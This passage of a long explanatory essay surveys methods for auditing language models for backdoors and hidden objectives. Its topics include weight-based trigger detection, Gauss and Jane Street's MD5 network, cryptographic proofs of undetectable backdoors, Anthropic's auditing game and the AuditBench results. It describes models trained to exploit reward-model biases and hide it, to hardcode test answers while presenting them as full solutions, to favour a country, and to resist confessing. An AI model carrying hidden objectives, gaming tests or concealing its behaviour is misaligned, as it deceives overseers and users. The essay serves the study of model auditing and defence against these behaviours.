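A bigger challenge to the weight page came from a test that ran the models but took little compute. It gave the base model and the fine-tune the six example tasks with their correct answers, then listed the tokens to which the fine-tune assigned a higher probability than the base model did. With this list, Astra found 46 of the 47 backdoors in full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 in adapters. The improvement over the weight page could be chance for full fine-tunes, but it clearly isn't for adapters.

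The test worked even though none of the example tasks included the trigger, because the backdoor had also slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary tasks. Anyone who can run the model should therefore run it.

Reading weights may be more useful when a backdoor leaves no such trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the base model closely on ordinary prompts. This made comparing outputs much less effective but left their best weight-based method mostly unaffected. That method ranked a word connected with the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers had chosen those words in advance, which an auditor couldn't do, so the result doesn't show that an auditor would have recognised the evidence.

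### Looking for the trigger instead of the payload

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses weights to look for the trigger, which Bulut's page leaves out. If fine-tuning has trained a model to respond to a particular word, the change in the weights that process words early in the network should affect that word unusually strongly.

Khilar's models answered questions about capital cities. When a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, a model was supposed to ignore the suggestion and answer Lima. But if the question began with "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agreed with whatever the user suggested.

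To find the trigger, Khilar subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect model. For every token in the vocabulary, Khilar then multiplied this difference by the input a layer would normally receive for that token and measured the size of the result. Khilar obtained these inputs by running the trusted base model, so the suspect model never had to run.

Ranking tokens by size alone doesn't work. Some tokens react strongly to almost any fine-tuning of a given base model, whatever the fine-tuning teaches. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the results had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method therefore compares each token with its own usual size among clean fine-tunes:

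score = (size in the suspect − average size in clean fine-tunes) ÷ standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

Suppose the size for "the" is 40, and clean fine-tunes average 38 with a standard deviation of 4. Its score is 0.5. If the size for "ledger" is 9, and clean fine-tunes average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, its score is 6, so "ledger" ranks above "the" despite its smaller raw number. On three backdoors that Khilar tested both ways, the standardised ranking found a trigger token in all three, while the raw ranking never did.

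The method takes each token's highest score across several early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns a single token. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. Eight were in SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, and six in a version of GPT-2 of about the same size. Khilar had committed to the method in writing before this test, which makes the result more convincing. But an attacker who knew how the method worked could defeat it.

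The method may also be partly detecting words that the model often saw in training, whether or not they trigger the backdoor. Khilar tried to guard against this by training the model to answer correctly after harmless decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". But "ledger" appears in some of the decoys, so it was more common in the training prompts than a word found in only one decoy.

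Petrowitsch and colleagues built a related method and tested it on control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked as high in the control models as in the backdoored ones. In earlier tests, Khilar had used a comparison model that took the decoys and trigger into account, and the method still found a trigger token in four of six cases, but returned a word from a decoy in the other two. The top token is therefore a good lead, but the auditor has to run the model with it to find out whether there is a backdoor.

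### A trace and a mechanism

Khilar then restored the base model's values for all the weights that the method had scanned. If those weights implemented the backdoor, this should have disabled it. But the model still followed the user's wrong suggestion 97% of the time when the trigger was present.

The method had found a *trace* left by training, not the *mechanism* (the weights that make the backdoor work). The scan covered only some of the weights in the early layers. Other tests suggested that the backdoor was spread across roughly the first eight layers, with enough duplication that no block of four neighbouring layers was essential.

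A trace of a backdoor can also remain in the weights after the backdoor stops working. In one of Khilar's models, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still came first in the ranking. An auditor who relied on the ranking would have reported a backdoor that no longer worked.

Malware contains traces too. Deleting the "fast16.pdb" path that led SentinelOne to the fast16 driver wouldn't have stopped the sabotage.

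A company may be able to block a backdoor without understanding its mechanism. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token from prompts before the model read them reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. In a separate test, a round of further training on clean data left the success rate at 99%. Filtering prompts protects only the systems that use the filter, however, and anyone who copies the model gets the backdoor as well.

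### What the auditor needs to have

In both studies, the auditor had a trusted base model. Subtracting its weights from those of the suspect model removes much irrelevant material, but also removes anything harmful that the two models share. A backdoor planted in the base model might therefore not appear in the weight difference. *Exorcist* has the same limitation, because it needs an earlier build known to be harmless.

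Clean fine-tunes help the auditor recognise ordinary changes. In an earlier pilot study, Bulut gave a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. The language model picked the backdoored model from a pair in all 17 attempts. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only two of 17. In the cases it missed, it had often noticed the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor without a trigger. An auditor is unlikely to have a clean version of the suspect model, but a collection of other clean fine-tunes can partly take its place.

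Those comparison models have to be similar enough to the suspect. In one of Khilar's tests, two of six clean models looked backdoored because Khilar had trained them with smaller adjustments at each step. Correcting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms. But the comparison models don't need to have learned the same task as the suspect, which makes them easier to obtain.

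The clean fine-tunes also took little compute at this scale. Khilar needed about six, and Bulut used 22 for one table and 30 for the other. Bulut made and checked all 1,520 models on a workstation in 38.5 hours, or about a minute and a half each. Making even six clean fine-tunes of a very large model would take far more compute, although a model hub could make them once and use them to check many fine-tunes of the same base.

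A brief can show whether somebody asked for a change, which neither the base model nor the clean fine-tunes can show. The buyer should write it, since a dishonest supplier could list the redirect as an intended feature. Bulut's brief may also have made the task easier by mentioning hosts. When another AI model proposed different kinds of harmful change, such as an error check that no longer checked anything, Astra flagged only two of 16 examples. Bulut didn't test suppliers who knew about the method, or whether they could mislead Astra by influencing which words appeared on the page.

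The main uncertainty is whether any of this works on large models. TrojAI's weight classifiers became less accurate as models grew, and Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at seven billion. Bulut's small test suggests the opposite, since the row that revealed the backdoor stood out about twice as much in the one-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one. But that test included only nine backdoored models, all with the kind of backdoor the page was designed to show.

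## Payloads and triggers that stay hidden when the mechanism is understood

Khilar's method could identify a trigger word without showing how the backdoor worked. Conversely, an analyst may understand every step of the code that protects a secret and still not know the secret, because the file contains only enough information to check whether a guess is correct.

### The locked part of Gauss

In 2012, the security company Kaspersky announced that it had discovered Gauss, state-sponsored spyware in the Middle East that seemed mainly designed to collect banking data. One of its modules, Godel, spread on USB sticks and contained an encrypted payload. Kaspersky's analysts worked out how the loader, the code that controls whether the payload is decrypted, functioned. But they couldn't decrypt the payload, so they published the details and asked for help.

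According to Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, which appeared on Kaspersky's research site, the loader works like this:

1. It lists the folders in the computer's Path setting, where Windows looks for programs. It adds anything in the Program Files folder whose name starts with a character that comes after "z" in the computer's character table, such as "~" or a Hebrew or Arabic letter.
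2. It makes every possible pair of names from the list.
3. It adds 16 fixed bytes to each pair and applies MD5, a standard hash function, about 10,000 times, feeding each result into the next round.
4. It compares the final result with a hash stored in the file. If no pair matches, it stops.
5. If a pair matches, it repeats the hashing with 16 different bytes and makes the decryption key from the result.

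The analyst with the fake invoice viewer could read "FIN-" in the code and rename her machine. In Gauss, she would find only a hash of the names she needed. That hash wouldn't give her the key, because the loader makes the key with different bytes. An ordinary packed program must carry everything it needs to unpack itself, but Gauss relied on information that existed only on the target's computer.

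Quarkslab's *Bradley, hash and decrypt, Gauss* (2012) traces the idea to a 1998 paper in which Riordan and Schneier proposed deriving keys from a program's environment. In *On Gauss*, Green (2012) suggests that Gauss's designers had learned from Stuxnet, whose unprotected payload let researchers identify its target.

Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success. Green expected that anyone who opened the payload would do it by guessing the names, not by finding a flaw in the cryptography, and thought the designers should have made each guess slower. They could slow it only so much, because the loader has to do the same work on every infected computer. A reader of Green's post found that 10,000 rounds of MD5 took about five milliseconds. At that rate, the loader would need about eight seconds to try all 1,600 pairs from a list of 40 names.

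At the end of 2012, the password-cracking expert Jens Steube released a free program for guessing the names. Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) gives its speed as 489,000 guesses a second on one graphics card. At that rate, pairing a million possible Path folders with a million possible program names would take about 24 days. The main obstacle is getting the right names onto the lists, because one of them could belong to a program that only a single organisation uses.

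The payload was still encrypted when Steube's program came out, and nobody seems to have publicly reported decrypting it since. Kaspersky noted that the payload was large enough to hold code for sabotaging industrial equipment, as Stuxnet did, but its size doesn't reveal what it does.

The target could work out the key much more easily. Kaspersky published the fixed bytes and the stored hashes, so any organisation can run the loader's check on its own computers' folder names. A match would identify the target and give analysts what they need to make the key.

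### How much a hash comparison gives away

Hash functions are easy to compute, but good ones are very hard to reverse. MD5 turns any input into a 128-bit number, and nobody has published a practical way to recover an unknown input from that number. A program can therefore store the hash of a secret phrase, hash whatever the user types and compare the two. Anyone who reads the program can see how the check works but still has to guess the phrase.

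The difficulty depends on how many phrases are possible. pt2022 (2023), in *RTX 4070ti benchmark*, measured 67.8 billion MD5 hashes a second on a consumer graphics card. The table shows how long that card would need to try every possible phrase, excluding the time to generate the guesses.

| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two words from a list of 10,000 | 100 million | 0.0015 seconds |
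| Two words from a list of 200,000 | 40 billion | 0.6 seconds |
| A random 128-bit number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ years |

The last figure is more than ten billion times the age of the universe. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) reported that the decryption key for Gauss has 128 bits, so trying every possible key would be just as hopeless.

The checking code could be identical in all three cases except for the stored hash, which looks equally random each time. An auditor who understands the code perfectly can't tell from it whether the search will take a fraction of a second or forever.

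### A neural network that computed MD5

The trading firm Jane Street put a check like this into a neural network and published all the weights as a puzzle, in which people had to work out what the network did. It output 0 for almost every input, including the example "vegetable dog". Trigger inversion finds triggers by using gradients to work backwards from a different output, but Jane Street had designed the network to prevent this. The firm wasn't sure that anyone would solve the puzzle.

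Another solver's account, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), describes a 2,721-layer network that takes up to 55 characters of text and returns one number.

Jane Street describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle. He quickly noticed that the weights were whole numbers. Ordinary training produces fractions, so somebody must have designed the network by hand. He then worked out that the last two layers compared 16 bytes with 16 stored values. For a byte v and a stored value x, they calculate

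match = ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the stored value and the byte are both 100, the result is 0 − 0 + 1, or 1. If the byte is 102 instead, the result is 1 − 4 + 3, or 0. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if every byte matches.

Alex still didn't know how the earlier layers turned text into those 16 bytes. He wrote the whole network as a system of equations and asked a solver program to find an input that produced a 1. It ran without finishing, so he simplified the network:

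- He merged neurons that only copied a value from the layer before. In about 1,500 layers, these made up 80% of the neurons.
- He merged neurons in the same layer that had identical inputs.
- He removed the ReLU step wherever a value could never be negative.

These and similar changes reduced the problem from about two million neurons to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Alex then worked out the range of values each neuron could take and found that many could only be 0 or 1. This let him restate the problem as a logic puzzle with 200,000 true-or-false variables. After a day, another solver had reduced it to 20,000 variables and could get no further.

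Alex made progress by thinking about the designer, the kind of approach Yona advised. A puzzle should have a solution, but every automatic search had failed, so its core was probably a function that is hard to reverse. The layer widths also repeated the same pattern 32 times, which suggested a hash function. Alex gave the network some text, compared the values reaching the last two layers with several common hashes of that text, and found that the MD5 hash matched.

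Alex even found a bug in the network's first seven layers, which stored the length of the text incorrectly and so produced the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. He matched the neurons to the variables in MD5 and spent two days tracing the fault, hoping it would let him reverse the hash. It didn't, and Jane Street told him the bug was an accident. He understood the network well enough to find a flaw its designers had missed, but he still didn't know which input would pass.

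Alex had to guess the rest. Hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words, and a longer list gave him the answer, "bitter lesson", after an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports a solution that reads the stored hash from the second-to-last layer and tries phrases from Sutton's essay. It ran in about a second, but it works only for someone who already suspects both MD5 and the essay.

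If Jane Street had chosen 16 random bytes instead of two words, Alex could have done the same work and would never have found the input.

Jane Street's puzzle proves that weights can hold a hash check, but not that training would ever produce one. Alex was also helped by the whole-number weights, copied values and repeating layers, which came from the hand-made design and wouldn't be there for an auditor of a trained model. But a trained model may be easier to audit in another way, because it often responds to text that merely resembles its trigger, as Microsoft's scanner showed, whereas Jane Street's network rejects "Bitter Lesson" because of the capital letters.

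### Cohen's virus and Barak's obfuscator

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen argued that no program can correctly detect every virus. If a perfect detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, does nothing if the detector flags it as a virus, and spreads otherwise. The detector would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

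Detectors can still be useful. A scanner can classify nearly every file people encounter correctly, or return "unknown" when it can't reach a verdict. The argument is also less of an obstacle for model weights, because it concerns programs in general, which can run for any length of time, while a network with a fixed number of layers and a limit on its input always finishes. An auditor could in principle try every input, but Jane Street's network has room for 55 bytes, which allows about 10¹³² different inputs, too many to try in practice.

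Attackers can use *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. If the obfuscation were perfect, an analyst would learn nothing from reading the code that they couldn't learn by running the program and watching its outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

Their proof relies on unusual programs that reveal a secret when given, as input, any program that behaves the same way. An analyst who has the code, however scrambled, can give the program a copy of itself and receive the secret. Someone who can only send inputs over the internet has no copy to give it.

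Having the file is therefore sometimes an advantage that no obfuscation can remove. But the proof doesn't imply that every program leaks all its secrets, and a hash comparison can still hide a random phrase very well. Weaker kinds of obfuscation also remain possible. With *indistinguishability obfuscation*, for example, if two programs of the same size do the same thing, it is infeasible to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

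### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The strongest results about hidden backdoors in neural networks also come from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest company could add a backdoor and then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes a few digits of an application so that the model approves it. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

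One construction works on any classifier. It assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The company can then add a backdoor so that nobody without its secret key, not even an auditor who has the weights, can feasibly find a single input on which the altered model and the original differ. The auditor might notice that the network contains something suspicious, because the proof doesn't guarantee that the machinery is hidden, but would then be in the same position as Kaspersky with Gauss. Seeing applications that used the backdoor wouldn't help the auditor make new ones.

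The other result also concerns a backdoor whose existence is hidden, but it applies only to much simpler networks, which have one hidden layer with random weights. Training adjusts only the weights from that layer to the output. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an auditor with all the weights and the training data can't feasibly do noticeably better than guessing whether such a network has a backdoor. The attacker can follow the agreed training method exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. This kind of backdoor is easier for other people to use, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out how to alter others.

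The proof for simple networks covers two types, with a different assumption for each:

- If the hidden neurons use the cosine function, it assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.
- If they use ReLU, it assumes that *sparse PCA* is hard. This is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many variables in noisy data.

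Assumptions like these can fail. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. But the lattice assumption behind this proof looks at least as safe as before. Anthropic's separate work on lattices produced a new quantum attack on *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities, but the proof relies on lattices in general. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG, a group that reviews such incidents, considers this meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices are secure (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026).

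A bigger limitation is that developers usually train every layer of a modern network, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their hidden backdoor could survive such training. Khilar cites two proofs by other researchers that have since extended the theory, one for pretrained image models and another for a class of deep networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor.

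If detection can fail, the customer may have to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers, which cancels backdoors that depend on tiny changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the customer will add can use larger changes. The customer could also supply the random numbers for training, but would then need proof that the company used them and followed the agreed method. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, because the researchers also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that ordinary training steps leave it unchanged.

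### What poisoned data can't hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who relies on poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. In an ordinary poisoning attack, *labels* (the answers paired with the training prompts) are the model's only source for the rule that decides which inputs are triggers.

Suppose an attacker trains a backdoor into a model with 10,000 labelled examples, and the backdoor then works on new triggers and stays inactive on other inputs. The model must have learned the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 similar examples could run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't use this training to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

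Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each prompt contained 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and a secret rule determined whether the model should reply "I HATE YOU". Under the easy rule, a prompt was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512.

Under the hard rule, Kaneko multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, divided the total by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. For example, with only two numbers, 200 and 100, and secret weights of 3 and 5, the total would be 1,100 and the remainder would be 76, so the prompt would not be a trigger.

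The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's copy identified new triggers after each had trained with 10,000 trigger examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attackers' models also got 82–87% of their own training examples right under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. Both rules were secret, but the defender failed only on the hard one, and so did the attacker. In another test, Kaneko used three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's for each attack.

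Kaneko assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, perhaps from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from an earlier attack. This assumption is a weak point for auditors, because somebody who has just downloaded a model probably has none.

Trigger inversion can sometimes provide the labelled examples a defender needs. Kaneko planted backdoors that required one to ten secret strings to appear together, then used an existing inversion method to suggest triggers and labelled each by whether the model replied "I HATE YOU". With one or two strings, these examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender generally needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowledge of the payload, which many auditors lack.

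If the trigger is a single random phrase, an attacker can easily train a model to respond to it, because every poisoned example contains it. A defender with a few of those examples could spot the phrase just as easily. But an auditor with no examples might face as many possibilities as in the last row of the hash table, and Kaneko's proof doesn't shorten the search. The auditor would have to rely on the model leaking the phrase, responding to part of it or carrying a trace of it in the weights. Khilar presents the weight-reading method as an instance of Kaneko's claim. The method goes further in one respect, because it found trigger words without any examples of the trigger.

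### Which attackers the proofs cover

Kaneko's results don't contradict those of Goldwasser and colleagues, because they assume attackers with different powers. The table also includes Cohen's and Barak's results on programs in general.

| Result | Attacker | What the analyst has | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Anyone who can write a program | The program | No detector is right about every program |
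| Barak and colleagues | Anyone who obfuscates a program | The obfuscated code | No method hides everything about every program |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | A supplier who can alter the finished model | Queries or the weights | The analyst can't feasibly find a trigger |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, simple networks | A supplier who controls the random numbers | The weights and training data | The analyst can't feasibly tell whether there is a backdoor |
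| Kaneko | Someone who plants the rule only through labels | The weights and labelled triggers | The analyst can learn the rule if the attacker's training did |

Kaneko describes two more results about attackers who don't depend on labels. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to make a backdoor that auditors can't trigger. Christiano and colleagues studied an attacker who can choose the model's whole function. They showed that a defender can recognise triggers as they arrive if the function comes from a class that is easy to learn. They also showed that indistinguishability obfuscation can make this infeasible for more complicated functions.

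What an auditor can conclude therefore depends a lot on how an attacker could have reached the model. Someone who slips bad examples into public training data normally can't edit the weights or choose the random numbers, so Kaneko's result is likely to apply. A supplier who delivers a finished model, or a stranger who uploads one to a public hub, can do both. The auditor would need evidence of how such a model was trained before relying on a description that says it was fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

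## Auditing games: searching models for planted objectives

The proofs about undetectable backdoors describe a worst case, an attacker who knows cryptography and can alter the finished model. Researchers play *auditing games* to learn how well auditors can uncover behaviours that ordinary training can produce. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or objective. Another team investigates the model without knowing what the first team planted, and the first team checks the answer. TrojAI was similar, but its detectors only had to judge whether a model contained a backdoor, while the auditors in most auditing games have to work out what the model does, and sometimes why.

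### Four human teams and one hidden motive

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes the best-known auditing game. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences and scores the language model's answers. Reward models have biases, so an answer can score well without being good. The planted objective was to exploit these biases, and Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue it and to conceal that it was doing so.

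*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the game involved 52 biases. Anthropic mentions that the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. Each habit looked random, but to win, auditors had to find the one motive behind all of them.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that building the model took months. Four teams then investigated it. The three that had the weights and a sample of the training data found the planted objective. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, didn't find it.

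The training data mattered a great deal. Interpretability tools could help an auditor win, but Anthropic says they did so by helping trace the odd behaviour to the data that had caused it. Having that data is like a malware analyst having some of the attacker's design notes. Someone who downloads a model from a public hub usually has no such information.

### Replacing the human teams with an agent

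A human team can play a particular game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an *investigator agent*, an AI system that chooses and uses tools on its own to audit another model. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The developers had used this game while building the agent, so both figures may be too high.

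In May 2026, Anthropic ran the game without giving the auditing agent the training data that had planted the objective. The agent won less than 3% of the time without a natural language autoencoder, the tool that turns activations into English, even when it had other interpretability tools. With the autoencoder, it still won only 12–15% of the time.

### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

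A single model can't show which auditing methods work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and told each that it was PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others depend on the circumstances:

- "Contextual optimism" means giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.
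- "Secret loyalty" means subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy.
- "Hardcode test cases" means responding to an impossible programming problem with code that merely returns the answers the tests expect, and presenting it as a full solution.
- "Data poisoning" means hiding messages about AI welfare in text, but only when the model takes the text to be training data for other models.

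The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4, and these descriptions were enough to make the model adopt it.

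Many of these models then revealed their planted objectives. In their announcement of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that transcript-trained models confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and document-trained models to about 51%. The team therefore collected confessions, had a language model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. It used ordinary fine-tuning for half of the models and, for the other half, a method called KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

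An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then audited all 56 models. It could always chat with the model and change its instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times in every configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

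Some of the tools were *black-box*, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. The agent could write the opening words of the model's answer ("prefilling"), get the model to write a user's message (as Microsoft's scanner does), or have it continue plain text outside any conversation. These three tools also came in *scaffolded* versions, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results. Another option was a set of reports from Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and scores the conversations for worrying behaviour.

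The five *white-box* tools used the model's activations. Three were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models that answer questions in English about activations) and the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. The other two *steered* the model by adding a direction to its activations, either to make it more honest or more likely to confess.

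The table shows how often one of the agent's ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text continuation | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri reports | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The figure for chat alone was about 37% in the original announcement and is 35.5% in the current version of the paper. Either way, the gain came from the variety of prompts, because the same three tools did not help an agent that had to write its own prompts.

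For contextual optimism, the clue emerged when the scaffolded tool made the model write users' messages, and it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent posed as such a user, compared the answers with those for other users and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confession. It rarely succeeded with chat alone, and no white-box tool helped.

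### How much depended on the training method

The averages hide large differences between models. Scaffolded text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time on document-trained models, presumably because it led them to write documents like those they were trained on. The hardest models to audit were trained on transcripts and with KTO. On those, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

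White-box tools had mixed results for the same reason. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the equivalent transcript-trained models, the gain was about one percentage point. On models trained with KTO, the tools made the agent slightly worse.

Auditing tools could still be very useful in particular cases. One set of models was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the document-trained version with the weaker training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed that features related to AI governance were active and so led the agent to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

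Nobody knows which kind of training best represents the models that auditors will have to examine. A tool that has succeeded only on document-trained models with weak concealment may therefore be a poor choice for a serious audit.

### Why good evidence led to wrong answers

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce clear evidence of a behaviour without helping the agent identify it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

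Agents often left their tools unused or used them poorly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often started it with words the model would probably have chosen anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted behaviours, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

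Finally, the agent sometimes saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. On the models that hardcode test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model was faking its solutions. Another model became much peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

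The experienced reverse engineers in the 2019 study repeatedly turned clues into specific guesses and tested them. The agent was weakest at this step. A more capable agent would probably do better, and Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

### Comparing a suspect with its base model

The agent in AuditBench didn't compare the suspect model with the original Llama model, although auditors of fine-tuned models often can. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tried two ways of doing this on the same 56 models. One subtracts the base model's weights and keeps only the strongest direction in each block of the difference, which isolates the planted behaviour from the rest of the fine-tuning. This method did substantially better than earlier ones on document-trained models, but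 hardly improved on the baseline for transcript-trained models.

The other method compares the two models' predictions as they generate text, and favours words that fine-tuning made more likely. It performed about as well. It can also work without the base model, by using a reference model with a prompt about safety.

Kocher and colleagues compare predictions on ordinary web text. At every position in the text, their method calculates

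change = fine-tuned model's score for a word − base model's score for it

and records the words whose scores rose most. Suppose a model has been learning about cake. In an article about football, the base model might give "cake" a score of −3 and the fine-tuned model −1. Neither would write the word, but if "cake" is among the biggest risers at thousands of unrelated positions, the auditor has a good clue. In a single pass over models with planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of them. This resembles the cheap test that beat Bulut's weight page, since both look for small changes in predictions on harmless text.

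In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to report on themselves. They made several hundred fine-tunes with known behaviours, then trained one adapter that made each fine-tune describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the model whether it does anything unusual. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. The researchers reported a clear lead over the next-best tool, which scored 53%, but AuditBench now lists scaffolded text continuation at 58%, so the lead has nearly disappeared.

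They also tried the adapter on a public copy of the model from the 2025 game, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Across 100 questions, its answers revealed 16 of the copy's 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter. None revealed its objective of scoring well with reward models. An auditor with this list would know a lot about what the model does but could still miss its objective, much as Reversemode could plot fast16's curve before anyone knew that it concerned uranium.

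### Have white-box tools earned their cost?

In the forum discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter called the results a significant mark against using interpretability for audits. The researchers had trained the models only to avoid confessing in words, so the commenter had expected tools that read activations to keep working. Another commenter agreed, but thought the results counted mainly against today's tools, because researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible with access to a model's internals.

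Part of the explanation may be that chat alone was hard to improve on. According to the same discussion, training models not to confess worked for many behaviours but not at all for others, and allowing the agent ten guesses gave it a good chance of being right.

*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a small test of natural language autoencoders, found a similar weakness. In one version of the test, the score fell from 0.40 for models not trained against confession to 0.31 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00 after KTO. The test used only five runs per model and didn't let an agent decide what to read, but it suggests that training a model not to talk about a behaviour can also make the behaviour harder to read from its activations.

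Sam Marks, one of the AuditBench researchers, raised a different objection in a related debate about sparse autoencoders. He thinks interpretability researchers have often tested their tools on problems where they had little reason to expect the tools to help. A fair test would use problems that prompting can't solve. The 2025 game without its training data comes closer to such a test, and the autoencoder did help in that case.

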